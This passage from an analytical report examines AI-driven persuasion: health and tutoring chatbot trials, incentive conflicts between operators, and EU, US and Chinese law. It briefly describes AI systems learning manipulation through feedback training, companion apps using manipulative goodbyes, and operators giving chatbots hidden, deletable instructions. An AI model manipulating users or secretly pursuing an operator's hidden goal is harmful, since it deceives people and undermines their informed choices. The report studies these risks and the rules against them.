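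The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising becomes central to the business. It isn't central yet, since a billion dollars a year from more than a billion weekly users is less than a dollar per user. But OpenAI already loosened one limit in April, two months after the launch, when it stopped excluding advertisements by default from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. It has kept its promise not to let advertisers change the answers, and the book experiment suggests that this limit matters most.

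## Can adaptive persuasion serve patients and students?

Patients and students often already share the operator's goal. Many people who consult a stop-smoking adviser want to stop, and a student who struggles with fractions usually wants to understand them. They may lack confidence, information or a reminder at the right moment, which a system that adapts to each person might supply. Some trials have found benefits. In others, a good leaflet worked as well as the adaptive system, or a chatbot changed people's feelings but not their behaviour.

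### Drawing out reasons and choosing the moment

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that gets people to voice their own reasons for changing. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works with smokers who know that smoking harms them but carry on. The counsellor asks open questions, restates what the smoker has said and praises their achievements, without giving orders or posing as an expert.

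Suppose a smoker writes that they would like to stop, but the cigarette break is their only quiet moment at work. The counsellor might reply that the quiet clearly matters to them and ask how else they could get it, rather than cite cancer statistics. The counsellor listens for "change talk" (reasons or plans to change) and "sustain talk" (reasons to carry on), and helps the smoker make a plan only once there is less sustain talk.

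The method still steers people, because the counsellor decides which of their remarks to pursue. A salesperson could use the same technique to draw out a customer's reasons for buying. It is easier to defend in a clinic because the smoker knows the counsellor's aim and the reasons are the smoker's own.

Just-in-time interventions are prompts that a system sends when they are likely to help, such as a message a few minutes before a smoker's usual break. The system needs a sign of the right moment, such as the time of day, a location, a step count or a report of stress. Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Bloom* that designers often optimise both the timing and the content of these prompts. A lender can use the same kind of information against someone, as in the earlier example of Ruth's loan offer at 1 a.m.

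### Two trials on the same vaccine

Two trials tested whether chatbots could persuade parents to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancers. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited parents online in three countries. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked through schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province, where most families pay for the vaccine themselves.

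| | US, UK and Canada | China |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 1,297 | 2,671 |
| Use of the chatbot | One conversation of at least three minutes | Two weeks of access |
| Comparison | No message, or a government leaflet | Usual care |
| Willingness to vaccinate | Rose at first, no detectable effect after 45 days | No detectable difference |
| Vaccination | No detectable difference | 7.1% booked or received it, against 1.8% |

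In the first trial, leaflets raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 0.53 SD compared with no message. A chatbot in GPT-4o's usual style raised it by 0.48 SD, and a version that wrote short, conversational replies raised it by 0.33 SD. The SD here is the spread that remained after adjusting for parents' earlier answers. After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a detectable effect, of 0.17 SD. The trial could have missed a modest effect on behaviour, because vaccination takes time to arrange and the trial was small for such a rare outcome.

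Both chatbots were given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, but the personalised conversations did no better than a generic text. A chatbot's advantage over text may depend largely on how much the text contains, which could explain why Hackenburg and colleagues earlier found conversation more persuasive than a written message. Their message had only 200 words, while the leaflets had 589 to 680 and parents had to spend at least three minutes on them. The conversational chatbot, the weakest of the three, also supplied the least information, averaging 373 words against 821 for the usual-style chatbot.

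Leaflets were also easier to finish. In the two chatbot groups of 324 parents each, 39 and 33 began the session but never gave a final answer, compared with 9 of the 325 in the leaflet group.

In the Chinese trial, the chatbot increased bookings but did not make more parents willing to vaccinate, probably because nearly three-quarters already were. Parents in the other trial were less willing at the start, with an average likelihood of vaccinating of 27 out of 100. A willing parent may still need to know whether a daughter is eligible, what the vaccine costs and where to book. Parents asked the chatbot many such questions, although they asked most often about safety. In the chatbot group, 49.1 per cent also consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6 per cent of the usual-care group. The chatbot may have worked largely by sending parents to someone who could arrange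 an appointment.

Sehgal and colleagues cite two other trials in China, on pneumococcal vaccination and HIV self-testing, in which chatbots changed behaviour. Those chatbots were rule-based or hybrid systems built into health services, which also suggests that practical help matters.

The Chinese result needs some caution. Of the 92 parents in the chatbot group who counted as successes, 75 had only made an appointment. Within the two weeks, 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the usual-care group received the vaccine. That second group also got no extra contact, so a plain reminder might have produced part of the effect.

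### Smoking, exercise and medication

Ali and colleagues tested their counselling chatbot on 106 smokers, most of whom had little confidence that they could quit. A week after one conversation, average confidence had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 on a scale of 0 to 10. The smokers also thought quitting slightly more important, but their readiness to quit now did not detectably change. In an earlier study of human counsellors, confidence rose by 2.5 points after five sessions over ten weeks.

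The study had no control group, which matters more than usual because the researchers had selected people for their low confidence. People chosen for a low score tend to score higher next time even without any intervention. By an automated count, 98 per cent of the chatbot's remarks followed the rules of motivational interviewing, compared with 92 per cent in good human demonstrations, but this does not show that anyone stopped smoking. A much larger trial of another chatbot, QuitBot, has enrolled 1,647 people, and its registry record, *Full Scale Randomized Trial of an Innovative Conversational Agent for Smoking Cessation*, still listed it as active in May 2026.

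Jörke and colleagues gave 54 people either an exercise app with a language-model coach or, as a control, the same app without one, and tracked their activity with wearable devices for four weeks. People with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app. They enjoyed exercise more, believed more strongly that it was doing them good and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. Both groups became more active, with no clear difference between them. The researchers suggest that a change of attitude may come before a lasting change of behaviour. This is possible, but a four-week study cannot show it, and 54 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the coach on activity.

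People's ratings of a coach may also be a poor guide to how well it works. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, the six-week comparison of exercise coaches mentioned earlier, the 13 participants often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful, yet their step counts rose more with the empathetic versions. With so few participants, this result is only a reason to measure steps as well as ratings.

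The strongest long-term evidence comes from diabetes prevention. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) describes a year-long trial that compared an AI app with programmes led by human coaches. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* reports that the app used a digital scale and sent personalised advice and prompts that adapted to the user. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports that, among 368 adults at high risk of diabetes, 31.7 per cent of the app group met a combined target for weight, activity or blood sugar, against 31.9 per cent of those with a human coach. The result is compatible with the app being up to 8 percentage points worse.

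*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that 93.4 per cent of the app group started the programme and 63.9 per cent completed it, compared with 82.7 and 50.3 per cent of those with human coaches. The app group's higher participation did not produce better results, and EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* reports that patients still valued the human connection a coach offers. Even so, matching human coaches for a year is a useful result for a health service that cannot hire enough of them. The trial had no untreated group, so it does not show how many people would have met the target without help.

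*Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* describes a tougher comparison, a trial in which 333 adults with high blood pressure measured it at home and used either an AI coaching app or a tracking app. After six months, the AI group's blood pressure was 2.0 mmHg lower than the other group's, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group was more confident about controlling its blood pressure, so confidence again improved without a clear improvement in health.

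*Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence* pooled six trials and found that chatbots made patients take their medicine more reliably, by 0.69 SD compared with standard care. Results varied so much between trials that this average means little. Two trials shorter than six months averaged 1.23 SD, while four longer ones averaged 0.45 SD (plausible range −0.10 to 1.00). The longer trials are more relevant because many of these patients need their medicine for life.

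### Talking people out of false beliefs

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent. That would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so many of those who changed their minds still leaned towards the theory. The result drew attention because earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had often failed. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan write in *Can AI persuade us?* that some interventions using conversational AI have since produced lasting reductions in false beliefs. They also call the technology dual-use, since the same kind of model can argue for a conspiracy theory.

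Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested a related method. Prebunking warns people about a false claim and explains what is wrong with it before they encounter it in full. Just before the 2024 US presidential election, 5,432 registered voters either talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or read an article written by GPT-4o. The material covered rumours about non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls, or, for the control group, a neutral subject. Everyone then read published articles that promoted the rumours.

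Prebunking lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale of 0 to 10. The control group agreed with the rumours slightly more after reading the articles, while the prebunked group agreed slightly less. When the researchers surveyed 4,385 of the voters again after the election, the effect was 0.20 points. Prebunking also raised confidence in the national election by 0.16 points at first, but this gain was no longer detectable after the election, when Republicans' confidence had jumped because their candidate had won.

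These effects are small. The immediate effect is about 7 per cent of the average starting score of 4.7, roughly a third of the reduction in the conspiracy study. But the conspiracy study did not take place in the last days of an election campaign, and the prebunking chatbot followed a fairly strict script instead of arguing freely.

Agreement with rumours on the topic each voter had not been warned about fell by even more, 0.48 points, and most of this effect lasted. Linegar and colleagues take this as a sign of broader resistance to misinformation. This is welcome only if people don't also start to dismiss true reports of problems. Reassuringly, a pooled analysis the paper cites found that such warnings generally help people tell reliable from unreliable information.

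The article reduced belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbot did. Only about one voter in nine was in the article groups, so the trial could have missed a small difference. As with the HPV leaflets, an operator should test a cheap text before paying for chatbot conversations. Anybody can also check a public text, whereas a million private conversations may each contain different mistakes.

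### Teaching, and persuading a student to carry on

A tutor is teaching when it explains why dividing a number by a half doubles it, and persuading when it tells a discouraged student that they are nearly there and should try one more problem. The teaching has worked if the student can later solve similar problems without the tutor. The persuasion has worked once the student carries on, but that is only useful if they learn as a result.

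Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a Gemini feature meant to lead students towards an answer. The trial included 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes, and the researchers asked teachers to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations. The reported significance level implies a plausible range of roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be large or very small.

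Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* puts the gain over eight weeks at 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, but this implies that typical progress there is slow, at only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year. In over 90 per cent of conversations, students tried to understand the material, not just get answers. Stronger students gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and their classmates. Google was also testing its own product, although it had registered its plans in advance.

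Because teachers used the tutor in lessons, the result may not apply to students who use one on their own. Some might rarely open it, and others might rely on it to do work they need to practise themselves. Persuading the second group to use it more would make that problem worse.

The trial measured the effect of having a tutor, so it can't show what the tutor's encouragement adds. The nearest comparison is the exercise coach, whose users enjoyed exercise more and stayed in the app far longer but were no more active. A direct test would give two groups of students the same tutor, with motivational messages for only one group, then examine both groups weeks later without any AI.

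Emotion-aware tutoring needs to be tested separately, because the heart-rate experiment described earlier involved adults arguing about opinions and provides little evidence about tutoring. A tutor that detects frustration might offer a better explanation, or it might just make the questions easier, which would keep the student working but teach less. Any benefit would also have to justify monitoring children's feelings, and EU law limits emotion recognition in schools.

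### How a good purpose can fail

The easiest mistake is to optimise whatever the system can measure. A school can count minutes of tutoring every day but may examine students only once a year, so a company that sells automated tutors has a reason to maximise minutes. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mobile Health Intervention (mDiabetes) to Reduce Diabetes Risk Behaviors* describes a health programme in rural India that uses reinforcement learning to choose two messages a week for each person. It also sends two questions and uses improvement in the person's score on them as the reward. This is closer to the goal than counting clicks, but the system could learn which messages get people to report healthier habits, whether or not they have adopted them. A planned trial listed on Syfrah aims to recruit 998 smokers and compare a chatbot built to hold people's attention with a control group, but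 it will judge the chatbot by whether tests confirm that people have stopped smoking.

An operator can also choose a goal that the person being persuaded doesn't share. An employer might offer a free wellbeing coach and reward it for reducing sick days. The coach would then earn rewards by persuading a worker with back pain to come in, even if a week's rest would help more. The worker may also find the offer hard to refuse if managers can see who has signed up.

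Refusing is harder still for children. A pupil who objects to a tutor building a profile of them cannot walk out of the lesson, and a young child cannot judge what that profile might reveal in ten years' time. Parents can agree on a child's behalf, but their agreement to mathematics tutoring should not count as agreement to a record of the child's moods and weaknesses. In the Chinese vaccine trial, parents used the chatbot and booked their daughters' injections, but vaccination there requires the child's assent as well as a parent's consent. If a system persuades only the parent, someone still needs to discuss the vaccine with the child.

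Health chatbots also collect unusually sensitive material, sometimes by design. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* describes check-in questions written to encourage people to say negative things about themselves, so that the chatbot coach could respond with empathy. The coach also asks for a stress rating from 0 to 5 and keeps summaries of earlier conversations. This makes sense in a supervised study with 13 volunteers, but a company with the same summaries could later use what people said about their worst moments to choose advertisements or set prices.

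Good general advice can be wrong for a particular person. Nearly everyone benefits from stopping smoking, but stopping can raise the blood level of some medicines, including the antipsychotic clozapine, so a patient may need a lower dose. Ali and colleagues had a second model check each reply for potential harm and ask for a new one if necessary. This check can catch a reply that encourages smoking, but not a danger that appears only in the patient's medical records.

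### One stop-smoking adviser, two operators

Suppose a clinic and a health insurer each run an adviser built on the same model and equally skilled at motivational interviewing. It can recommend chat support alone, which costs £5 and helps 12 in 100 smokers to stop, or chat support with medication, which costs £200 and helps 20 in 100 (these figures are invented). The clinic rewards the adviser for each patient who is not smoking six months later, so the adviser recommends medication to everyone who can safely take it.

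The insurer rewards the adviser for money saved. If each customer who stops smoking saves the insurer £1,000 before moving to a competitor, medication produces no net saving per customer on average (0.20 × £1,000 − £200 = £0), while chat support alone saves £115 (0.12 × £1,000 − £5). The adviser therefore steers people away from medication, and 80 fewer people in every 1,000 stop smoking. It can do this without lying, by asking smokers about their worries over side effects and reflecting those worries back to them, so that the decision feels like their own.

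The conflict disappears if the insurer saves more than about £2,440 per person who stops, because the savings from the eight extra people who stop in every 100 then cover the cost of the medication. An insurer that keeps its customers for decades might therefore want the same thing as the clinic, although the two also differ in ways other than cost.

| Situation | Clinic | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
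| The smoker relapses | Staff offer more help | The premium may go up, so the smoker has a reason to hide it |
| The smoker mentions heavy drinking | A nurse can follow it up | The remark may affect a future claim or price |
| The smoker takes clozapine | A doctor can adjust the dose | The adviser may not know about it |
| The smoker doesn't want to quit | They can still get other care | They may lose a discount |

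A clinic can have bad incentives too. If its funder pays for each success, the clinic has a reason to favour smokers who would probably have quit anyway, or to keep pressing those who have said no. But a smoker can usually tell a clinic the truth without being worse off for it, which matters because motivational interviewing depends on people saying what they really think.

The insurer could get most of the same benefit by paying an independent clinic to run the adviser and receiving only the total number of people who had stopped. Customers' premiums would not depend on what they told the adviser. The clinic would also have to control the choice of medication, because otherwise the insurer could still save money by refusing to pay for the treatment that works best.

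## What does the law already forbid or require?

The European Union, the United States and China have no law specifically on adaptive influence systems, but operators must follow rules on manipulation, advertising, personal data, selling and telephone calls. Many of these rules are older than today's chatbots. The EU has gone furthest and bans harmful manipulation by AI. American law protects consumers from deception but also strongly protects political speech, while China restricts both emotional manipulation and political content.

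### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, its bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions. A system breaks the ban only if it meets all four:

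1. Someone sells the AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

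The second condition covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so it is broader than the philosophical account of manipulation as hidden influence. The operator also need not intend to manipulate anyone. The guidelines include systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or because training on human feedback rewards those techniques. Williams and colleagues produced the latter result with simulated users. Merely incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

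For the third condition, a regulator normally considers how an average member of the targeted group would react. If the manipulation is highly personalised, the regulator can consider its effect on a particular individual instead. The guidelines also borrow from EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision, so an operator can't defend a system just by showing that everything it said was true.

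The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as long as the operator is open about the system's aims, provides accurate information and leaves people free to decide. For example, the Commission considers it persuasion if a system analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to give them better support, but manipulation if it secretly detects when a customer is most likely to accept a higher price.

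### How much harm is significant?

The fourth condition excludes many systems that meet the other three. The European Commission's example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover it, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit is larger. This part of the law therefore doesn't help someone who thinks hidden influence is wrong in itself.

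Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines mention a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour, but they allow an appealing, human-like companion when it is unlikely to cause serious harm.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only where the harm is significant. The loan offer to Ruth, the widow in the earlier example, shows how narrow these bans are. If she lived in the EU, her loneliness would not count under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely. Her debt might, since the guidelines mention over-indebtedness. Article 5(1)(a) could cover a companion that exploited her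 grief. But she would lose £117 over a year, which a regulator might not consider significant unless it pushed her into further debt.

The EU's consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, even if they cause no significant harm. It treats hiding the commercial purpose of a message as misleading. A recipe assistant that recommends a brand without disclosing that the recommendation is paid would probably break this law, even if the product were good.

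### Emotions at school and work

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, posture or typing rhythm. On this interpretation, the ban covers an AI tutor that detects frustration from a pupil's typing speed but not one that detects it from the words the pupil types, although the second may be at least as good at choosing when to encourage the pupil.

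The law also depends on where the system is used. Someone learning a language at home may use an app that reads emotions from their voice, but a school can't require its pupils to use it. A call centre may track its customers' anger but not its staff's. Outside schools and workplaces, biometric emotion recognition is a high-risk use, so it is legal subject to extra duties, and operators have to tell people about it. The chatbot in the virtual reality experiment read heart rate and pupil size, and participants weren't told. A company that did this to customers would break the disclosure duty.

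### Disclosure now, stricter duties later

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required that people interacting with a chatbot know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* reports that publishers must also label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain who has to comply. None of these rules requires a chatbot to reveal what its operator wants the user to do.

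The AI Act classes electoral persuasion as high-risk. European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or how people vote, such as a chatbot that argues with voters. Tools that only help to organise a campaign, such as a program that plans which streets to canvass, are exempt because voters never see their output.

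High-risk systems need risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category, because standards and national regulators were not ready. The amending law left the manipulation ban unchanged. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the law added two bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on sexual images made without consent and on child abuse material.

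The European Union also kept a grace period, which may matter more than the delay and gives vendors a reason to launch early. A vendor that lawfully sells a campaign chatbot before December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether retraining the chatbot on each week's conversations would count as such a change.

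Whether a system is high-risk also depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. A system openly sold for electoral persuasion falls within the category, but if the owner of a general assistant secretly slants its answers about candidates, the documentation would probably still describe it as a general assistant. A regulator would have to discover the slant before it could show that influencing votes was an intended purpose.

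### Political advertising and personal data

For political campaigns, the EU's regulation on political advertising is a more immediate constraint. It has applied since October 2025 and requires political advertisements to carry a label identifying who paid for them. According to the European Commission's summary, an operator may target people online only with personal data collected from them and with their explicit consent. It may not profile them using sensitive data, such as data on political opinions, religion or health, and it may not target anyone more than a year below voting age. It must also explain how it used AI in the targeting.

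The definition of political advertising covers more than paid slots on a website. The European Commission's *Draft guidance on political advertising* (2025) includes messages that a party produces in-house and messages that form part of a wider campaign. Purely private messages are exempt. A party's chatbot would therefore probably count, even though each voter has a different conversation with it.

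The regulation has reduced the supply of political advertising in the EU. Google and Meta both stopped selling political advertisements there, and Meta blamed the regulation's requirements, which it called unworkable. This may have made it relatively more attractive for parties to talk to voters through their own chatbots.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the message is political. An operator needs a legal basis to build a profile and must tell people what it does with their data. People can object to the use of their data for direct marketing. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact also count as sensitive. An inference about personality could therefore count as sensitive if it reveals how someone is likely to vote. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed changes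 to the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

### Platforms, large models and the Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It also bans them from showing children advertisements based on profiling, and from showing anyone advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data. The largest platforms and search engines must assess and reduce risks to society, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) deal specifically with risks to elections. The duty to assess and reduce these risks is one of the few legal duties that concern effects on a whole population, but it does not cover a small company's chatbot.

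Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a similar duty, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. The code, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers should always assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among powerful decision-makers, including by personalised targeting over several turns of conversation. Akbulut and colleagues note that both the AI Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome.

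The code's focus on whole populations suits the problem well. But it applies to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so it would not cover the small model that Hackenburg and colleagues made more persuasive with a reward model.

Consumer law may soon change too. The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself. It would also treat a "specific misfortune" that impairs a consumer's judgment as a vulnerability, which might cover Ruth's bereavement. The proposal omits a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, although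 the Commission's own impact assessment had favoured one. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only a year after the law enters into force.

### Deceiving consumers in the United States

The main federal law is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has held since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be substantial. This makes its test easier to apply to automated persuasion than the EU's manipulation ban, but its policy excludes most purely emotional harm.

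The FTC can act against a persuasive shopping assistant that hides a sponsorship. It has much less power over a political campaign, because asking for votes is not commerce. In 2019 it did issue an order against Cambridge Analytica, but for falsely telling Facebook users that a quiz would not collect their names or other identifying information. The order did not depend on whether using personality profiles to influence voters was wrong.

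Some states have gone further. California's bot law of 2019 makes it illegal to use an undisclosed bot online to deceive someone into buying something or to influence their vote. A clear disclosure is a complete defence. The law defines "online" in terms of public websites and applications, so it is doubtful whether it covers ordinary text messages.

New York and California also have laws on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025 and January 2026 respectively. Both require operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to tell users that they are talking to a machine (in California, only if a reasonable person might be misled). New York requires reminders at least every three hours. California requires them for users the operator knows are children, and lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

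These laws address the most dangerous conversations, not persuasion in general. An early version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision. An app could probably comply with both laws and still try to keep a user from leaving by saying it wanted "to say one more thing".

### Calls, texts and political speech

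The Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires callers to get consent before using an artificial voice in calls to mobile phones, including political calls. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. People who receive illegal calls can claim $500 for each, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. If an AI voice campaign called 10,000 people once each without their consent, the damages could reach $5 million at the lower rate.

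A campaign can need a voter's consent for a chatbot to call them but not for the same chatbot to text them. The law restricts texts from an automatic dialling system, but in 2021 the Supreme Court decided that such a system must use a random or sequential number generator. A campaign that texts named people from a voter file usually does not use one.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the restrictions legislators can add. Courts give political speech the strongest protection, and the Supreme Court has extended it to anonymous leaflets and to some lies. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of what each doctor prescribed to tailor their sales pitches. It objected that the law restricted particular speakers and a particular kind of message. A state would probably find it even harder to stop a political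 campaign from using personal data in this way.

Disclosure rules are more likely than bans to survive a court challenge, since the Supreme Court has upheld requirements to identify who paid for election advertisements. But in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material, partly because its labelling rules made parody too difficult. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's own output is speech. In 2025 another federal judge declined to accept that it is, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death. The question matters less for a campaign chatbot, because the campaign can argue that the chatbot's messages are the campaign's own speech.

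### Emotional dependence in China

Chinese law addresses emotional influence more directly. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on human-like interactive AI in December 2025, and the final measures took effect in July 2026. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally.

The draft prohibited providers from using emotional manipulation to harm users, or "emotional traps" to lead them into unreasonable decisions. Providers could not aim to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. They had to look for signs of dependence and extreme emotion, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. This last duty would address the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues measured, which Californian and New York laws largely do not regulate.

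To detect dependence, a provider must monitor users' moods closely, but a persuader could use the same information to choose the right moment for an offer. The draft therefore restricted the use of sensitive conversations for training without separate consent, but providers would still need to collect them.

Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, a company that markets to people by automated means must offer an option that does not rely on their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, forbid designs that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Generative AI services for the public must also avoid content that the state considers a threat to its power or to national unity. These rules restrain companies much more than they restrain the government's own efforts to influence people.

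### One campaign chatbot under three legal systems

Suppose a political party runs a chatbot on its website and by text message. The chatbot introduces itself as the party's AI and makes only true claims. It infers personality traits from what a voter types and uses them to choose its arguments. It might tell an anxious voter about the party's policy on crime, and an adventurous one about the party's plans for new industries.

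| Feature | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a candidate | Legal, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Strongly protected | Possible only within limits set by the state |
| Telling voters that it is an AI | Required | Required in some states | Required |
| Inferring personality | Needs explicit consent, and illegal if the profile uses sensitive data | No general federal restriction on campaigns | Needs a legal basis, usually consent |
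| Choosing arguments to fit the traits | Probably outside the manipulation ban, but doubtful under the advertising rules | Legal | Users must be able to refuse personalised marketing, but its application to politics is doubtful |
| Speaking in an AI voice by phone | Subject to the same rules, plus national rules on calls | Needs prior consent for mobile phones | Subject to the same political limits |

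The EU's manipulation ban would probably not apply, because the chatbot is open about its purpose and tells the truth, and voting for a lawful party is hard to describe as significant harm. The ban could apply if the chatbot deliberately frightened anxious voters so badly that they could no longer weigh the arguments.

The advertising rules are a bigger obstacle. The party needs explicit consent, and the data must come from the voter. It's unclear whether a trait the chatbot infers from the voter's messages counts as data from the voter. A high score for neuroticism might also reveal something about the voter's health, and other traits might reveal political leanings. The safest course would be to drop the personality profile. The party would probably lose little by doing so, since personalisation added little in the largest study.

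Even if the party dropped the profile, voters would still tell the chatbot their political opinions. These are sensitive data under the GDPR, so the party would normally still need explicit consent to process them. It is also unsettled whether replying to an opinion that someone has just expressed counts as profiling. If it does, the law would prevent the chatbot from responding to voters' opinions as canvassers do on the doorstep.

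In the United States, the party could probably keep the profile. The FTC has little power over the party. California's privacy law treats inferences about someone's psychology as personal information, but it applies to businesses, not campaigns. A vendor that sold the party's data might have duties of its own. The party would mainly need to follow state disclosure rules and avoid unsolicited AI voice calls.

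The example hardly applies in China, where citizens directly elect only the lowest levels of people's congress and the authorities tightly control who can stand and campaign. An independent candidate's chatbot would be in legal danger because of its political content, even if it misled no one. A chatbot that promoted official policy would face far fewer obstacles.

### Proving harm to one person

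Someone who sues over a bad decision may struggle to prove that a message caused it. In the earlier flu example, 26 per cent of people booked after an honest message and 35 per cent after a false one. If the false claim put nobody off, it caused about a quarter of the bookings that followed it (9 of every 35). Any one patient who booked after the false message would probably have booked after the honest one too, and nobody can tell which patients were the exceptions.

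A message is more likely than not to have caused a particular decision only if it more than doubles the rate of that decision. Most measured effects of AI persuasion on behaviour are well below a doubling. Ruth's loan offer meets that threshold, because the manipulative version raised acceptance from 5 to 20 per cent and so caused three-quarters of the loans, but the size of her loss is then a problem.

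This is less of an obstacle for regulators, because the AI Act requires only that significant harm be reasonably likely. They can rely on experiments and company records covering many people. The act gives individuals no right to compensation, so they have to seek it under other laws. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people to prove that an AI system had caused them harm.

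### Small harms to many people

A shopping assistant that leads ten million people to waste €5 each does €50 million of damage. The European Commission lists the number of people affected as one factor in deciding whether harm is significant under the AI Act, but says the effects on each individual must always be material. A €5 loss would probably fail that test, however many people suffered it. This gap is mainly in the AI Act, because EU consumer law has no such threshold and the FTC can add small losses together.

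Politics has no equivalent of consumer law, which doesn't apply here because voters haven't bought anything. If a popular assistant shifts 30,000 votes, as in the earlier estimate, no individual voter has suffered a loss that a court could measure. In the EU, the rules that come closest to covering this harm are the largest platforms' duty to assess risks to elections and the code for powerful models. Neither gives a voter an obvious way to challenge the result.

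### Goals that leave no trace

An operator can give a model a hidden instruction and delete it the same day. The conversations may survive, but each might look ordinary. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, for example, the chatbot rarely acted on its hidden instruction. Someone with only their own chat history would find it very hard to prove that an instruction existed.

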